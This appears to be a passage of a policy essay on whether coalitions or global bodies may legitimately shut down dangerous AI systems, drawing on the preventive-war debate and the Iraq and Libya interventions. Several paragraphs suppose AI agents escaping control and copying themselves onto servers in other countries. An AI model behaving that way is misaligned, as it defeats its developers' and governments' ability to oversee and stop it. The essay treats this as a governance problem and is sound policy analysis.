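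Opponents would have obligations too. Banta (2018) explains in *Grasping neither war nor peace* that if the review vindicated the intervention, states that had stayed out might have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace. At present, a permanent member can block a justified action with few consequences for itself.

Reviewing a shutdown of an AI system would be harder than checking Iraq for weapons. If a coalition stopped a training run halfway, reviewers could not observe what the finished model would have done, and if it destroyed the computers, they might have nothing to examine. A contract for AI should therefore require whoever carries out the action to preserve the model and its records, under seal, for independent testing. Even then, the review would be lopsided. If an action were blocked and a disaster followed, that would suggest the opponents had been wrong, but if no disaster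 followed, they might only have been lucky.

### The 2005 critique

Steven Lee replied to Buchanan and Keohane in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that a careful procedure does not make it right to attack someone. He thought they had not explained how a state can be morally liable to attack when others only expect it to commit aggression, which any justification must do. In his notes he added that the body reviewing proposals might one day become a real court, but that this prospect did not legally justify states intervening now.

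Lee's related conference paper, *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, compares states with individuals. The law lets people defend themselves against an attack that has begun, even if no blow has landed. It also punishes conspiracy and attempted crimes, but only once the offender has taken some action. It does not allow people to attack somebody they expect to become violent one day.

Lee also thought preventive attacks would cause more wars. One attack makes the next easier to excuse and gives aggressors a pretext. It also makes rivals fear a surprise attack, which may lead them to strike first. He thought requiring an international body's permission would not solve this, because the body would still have to make disputed predictions that are open to bias, and that a flat prohibition would be easier to apply.

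In *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane defended their claim that an appropriate institutional process could justify preventive force. Buchanan later answered the point about liability more directly. According to Banta, he argued that a state may defend itself against people who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk", even if the harm is further off.

Buchanan's reply suits AI better than it suits many of the wars he was discussing, because a developer that continues a reckless training run is already acting and can impose a risk without wishing anyone harm. But the reply establishes the developer's liability only if the risk is real and the developer is wrong to take it, both of which are usually disputed. It also does not show that the developer's neighbours or the host country's soldiers are liable to attack, so Lee's objection remains strong against bombing a data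 centre.

His objection is much weaker against milder measures. A health inspector may close a restaurant before anyone falls ill, without proving that the owner is guilty of anything. The EU could suspend a model on similar grounds, as long as the developer had a quick way to challenge the decision.

Banta criticises the scheme for neglecting what happens after a war. He imagines a 2003 invasion of Iraq that follows the proposed rules, and concludes that the new institutions would not do enough to prevent the likely harm afterwards. Anyone who proposes shutting down an AI system should likewise specify who will keep dependent services running immediately after the shutdown.

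### From a coalition of democracies to consent in advance

Buchanan and Keohane later came to oppose letting a coalition of democracies authorise force. They still thought that free media and independent courts helped democracies make better decisions than other governments. But democratic leaders answer to their own citizens and may discount the harm they do to foreigners, or pursue strategic interests while talking about human rights. Stricter reviews could reduce that problem.

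They found a second problem harder to fix. Russia and China would see the coalition as a hostile alliance and might form one of their own. They might also stop cooperating on other matters, such as trade and climate change. The harm would be greater for AI, because almost any lasting limit on frontier models needs China's cooperation.

Their alternative was the precommitment regime, in which a state agrees in advance that named others may intervene on its territory in defined circumstances. They designed it for fragile democracies. An elected government that feared a coup could sign a contract authorising several democratic states to intervene if soldiers overthrew it. Those states would not need the Security Council's approval, though nine of the Council's fifteen members could cancel the contract in a procedural vote, where no veto applies.

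The trigger for intervention has to be clear. Buchanan and Keohane would accept a violent overthrow as a trigger, but not a complaint that an elected government was becoming more authoritarian, because outsiders could dispute that endlessly. A legitimate government could withdraw its consent at any time, but the leaders of a coup could not. Buchanan and Keohane admit that the guarantors might break their promise. They believe such contracts are lawful, though the dispute over the African Union's right to intervene shows that many lawyers would disagree where force is involved.

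### Would a host state sign?

The United States would have little reason to sign a contract that let foreigners shut down OpenAI's computers in Texas. A fragile democracy signs a contract allowing outside intervention to protect itself from a coup, but most of the benefit of an AI contract might go to people abroad. American officials would also fear giving rivals access to valuable technology. China would object for the same reasons, and its government opposes outside intervention on principle.

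Countries that host data centres for foreign companies are more likely to agree to outside intervention. Malaysia, for example, may lack the technicians to deal with an escaped system on a foreign company's servers, and it has no major AI company of its own to protect. It could agree to let named experts enter a data centre, or disconnect it remotely, if Malaysian officials fail to contain a confirmed escape within a few hours. Chip suppliers could require such a contract for large sales, much as Buchanan and Keohane suggest that other countries could require one for joining a trade agreement.

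The United States might join a narrow agreement if it gained something in return. An American company whose agents had copied themselves to servers in several countries would want permission to disable them there quickly. Other governments could grant it on condition that their own experts could do the same to escaped foreign agents on American servers. The agreement would cover only systems that nobody controls, not ordinary training runs, so no government would have to give up its AI programme.

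Even this contract would need a trigger that does not depend on the host's opinion at the time, such as matching evidence from two independent laboratories. It would also need a notice period for withdrawal. Buchanan and Keohane let a legitimate government withdraw at will, which makes sense for a country protecting itself, but a host state protecting a developer could use the same right to cancel the contract once the escape began.

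### Iraq: a coalition that authorised itself

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of serious consequences if it did not. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution to clear the way for war. They dropped it on 17 March 2003, and the invasion began three days later, although UN inspectors had asked for more time. Britain argued that earlier resolutions already authorised the use of force. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

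Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war concluded that the government had gone to war before peaceful options had run out, and had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. It called how the government decided on a legal basis "far from satisfactory", according to JURIST. The inquiry also found that Britain was undermining the UN Security Council's authority, although British ministers had accused France of weakening the Council by threatening a veto.

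More than 40 governments publicly supported the invasion of Iraq, but their support was poor evidence that it was justified, since many of them relied on American intelligence or wanted to stay on good terms with the United States. Agreement within an AI coalition could be equally poor evidence if all its members relied on one laboratory's tests. The invading governments also never had to agree in advance to an outside review with penalties, a weakness that Buchanan and Keohane's contract was meant to correct.

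A false alarm also makes people less willing to believe the next warning. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that after Iraq, winning even American agreement to another preventive war would be close to impossible. The United States and Israel did use preventive force against Iran in 2025, but without broad international agreement. If a coalition shut down a popular AI model and tests then showed it was harmless, other governments might ignore a later, better-founded warning.

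### Libya: a mandate that grew

Global bodies can make bad decisions too. On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians. The vote was 10 to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution ruled out a foreign occupation force but set no end date for the operation.

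NATO and its partners stopped the advance on Benghazi and then kept bombing for seven months. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. Rebels killed him on 20 October, and the Council ended the mandate a week later. Russia and China accused NATO of going beyond the resolution, and so did South Africa, which had voted for it.

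NATO governments argued that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi's forces could attack them. The resolution was broad enough to allow that reading, but several governments that had let it pass would have opposed a resolution to overthrow Gaddafi. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee found that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change. It also thought the government had failed to notice how much others had exaggerated the threat to civilians. Russia cited Libya when it vetoed action on Syria in October 2011, so Syrians bore some of the consequences of NATO's broad reading of the mandate.

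A mandate to stop an escaped AI agent could expand in the same way. Governments might start by disconnecting infected servers and end up deleting the developer's models or demanding that its managers be removed. To prevent this, the authorisation should name the system and the permitted measures, and expire after a few days unless the authorising body's members vote to renew it.

### Global and smaller bodies compared

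The Security Council has global powers but only fifteen members, and no country in Africa or Latin America has a permanent seat. A coalition of India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil would represent more people than the five permanent members combined. A smaller body can therefore be more inclusive than the Council by population, but the coalitions most able to act on AI, which control chips and cloud services, would usually be less inclusive. They could partly make up for this by giving threatened countries a vote as well as a hearing.

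A smaller body is not necessarily faster. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq within four days in 1990, whereas governments without an existing organisation may spend weeks agreeing on who is in charge. But if a permanent member is determined to block action, the Council may be unable to act until that country has a different government. A smaller body whose members already share procedures can begin without waiting for the host state to change its mind.

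Global decisions can also be hard to reverse. The UN Security Council's main economic sanctions on Iraq lasted from August 1990 until May 2003 because lifting them required the agreement of the United States and Britain. By contrast, the European Commission can lift its own restriction on a model, and a court can cancel it. Waiting can also have irreversible consequences, for example if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights while governments negotiate. A smaller body therefore has the stronger case for acting when it can undo its measure and delay would rule out milder options. If the only measure left is to destroy something, the body should need much better evidence and should still stay within the law.

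The clearest advantage of global agreement is that it reduces the risk of retaliation. If the UN Security Council authorises an action, no permanent member has vetoed it, so the most dangerous potential opponents have less reason to retaliate. A coalition acting without the Council has no such assurance. When the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its power in online advertising, Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. That was an ordinary competition case, and a coalition that restricted a leading American AI model should expect a harsher response. Its members would need to agree beforehand on how to share the losses.
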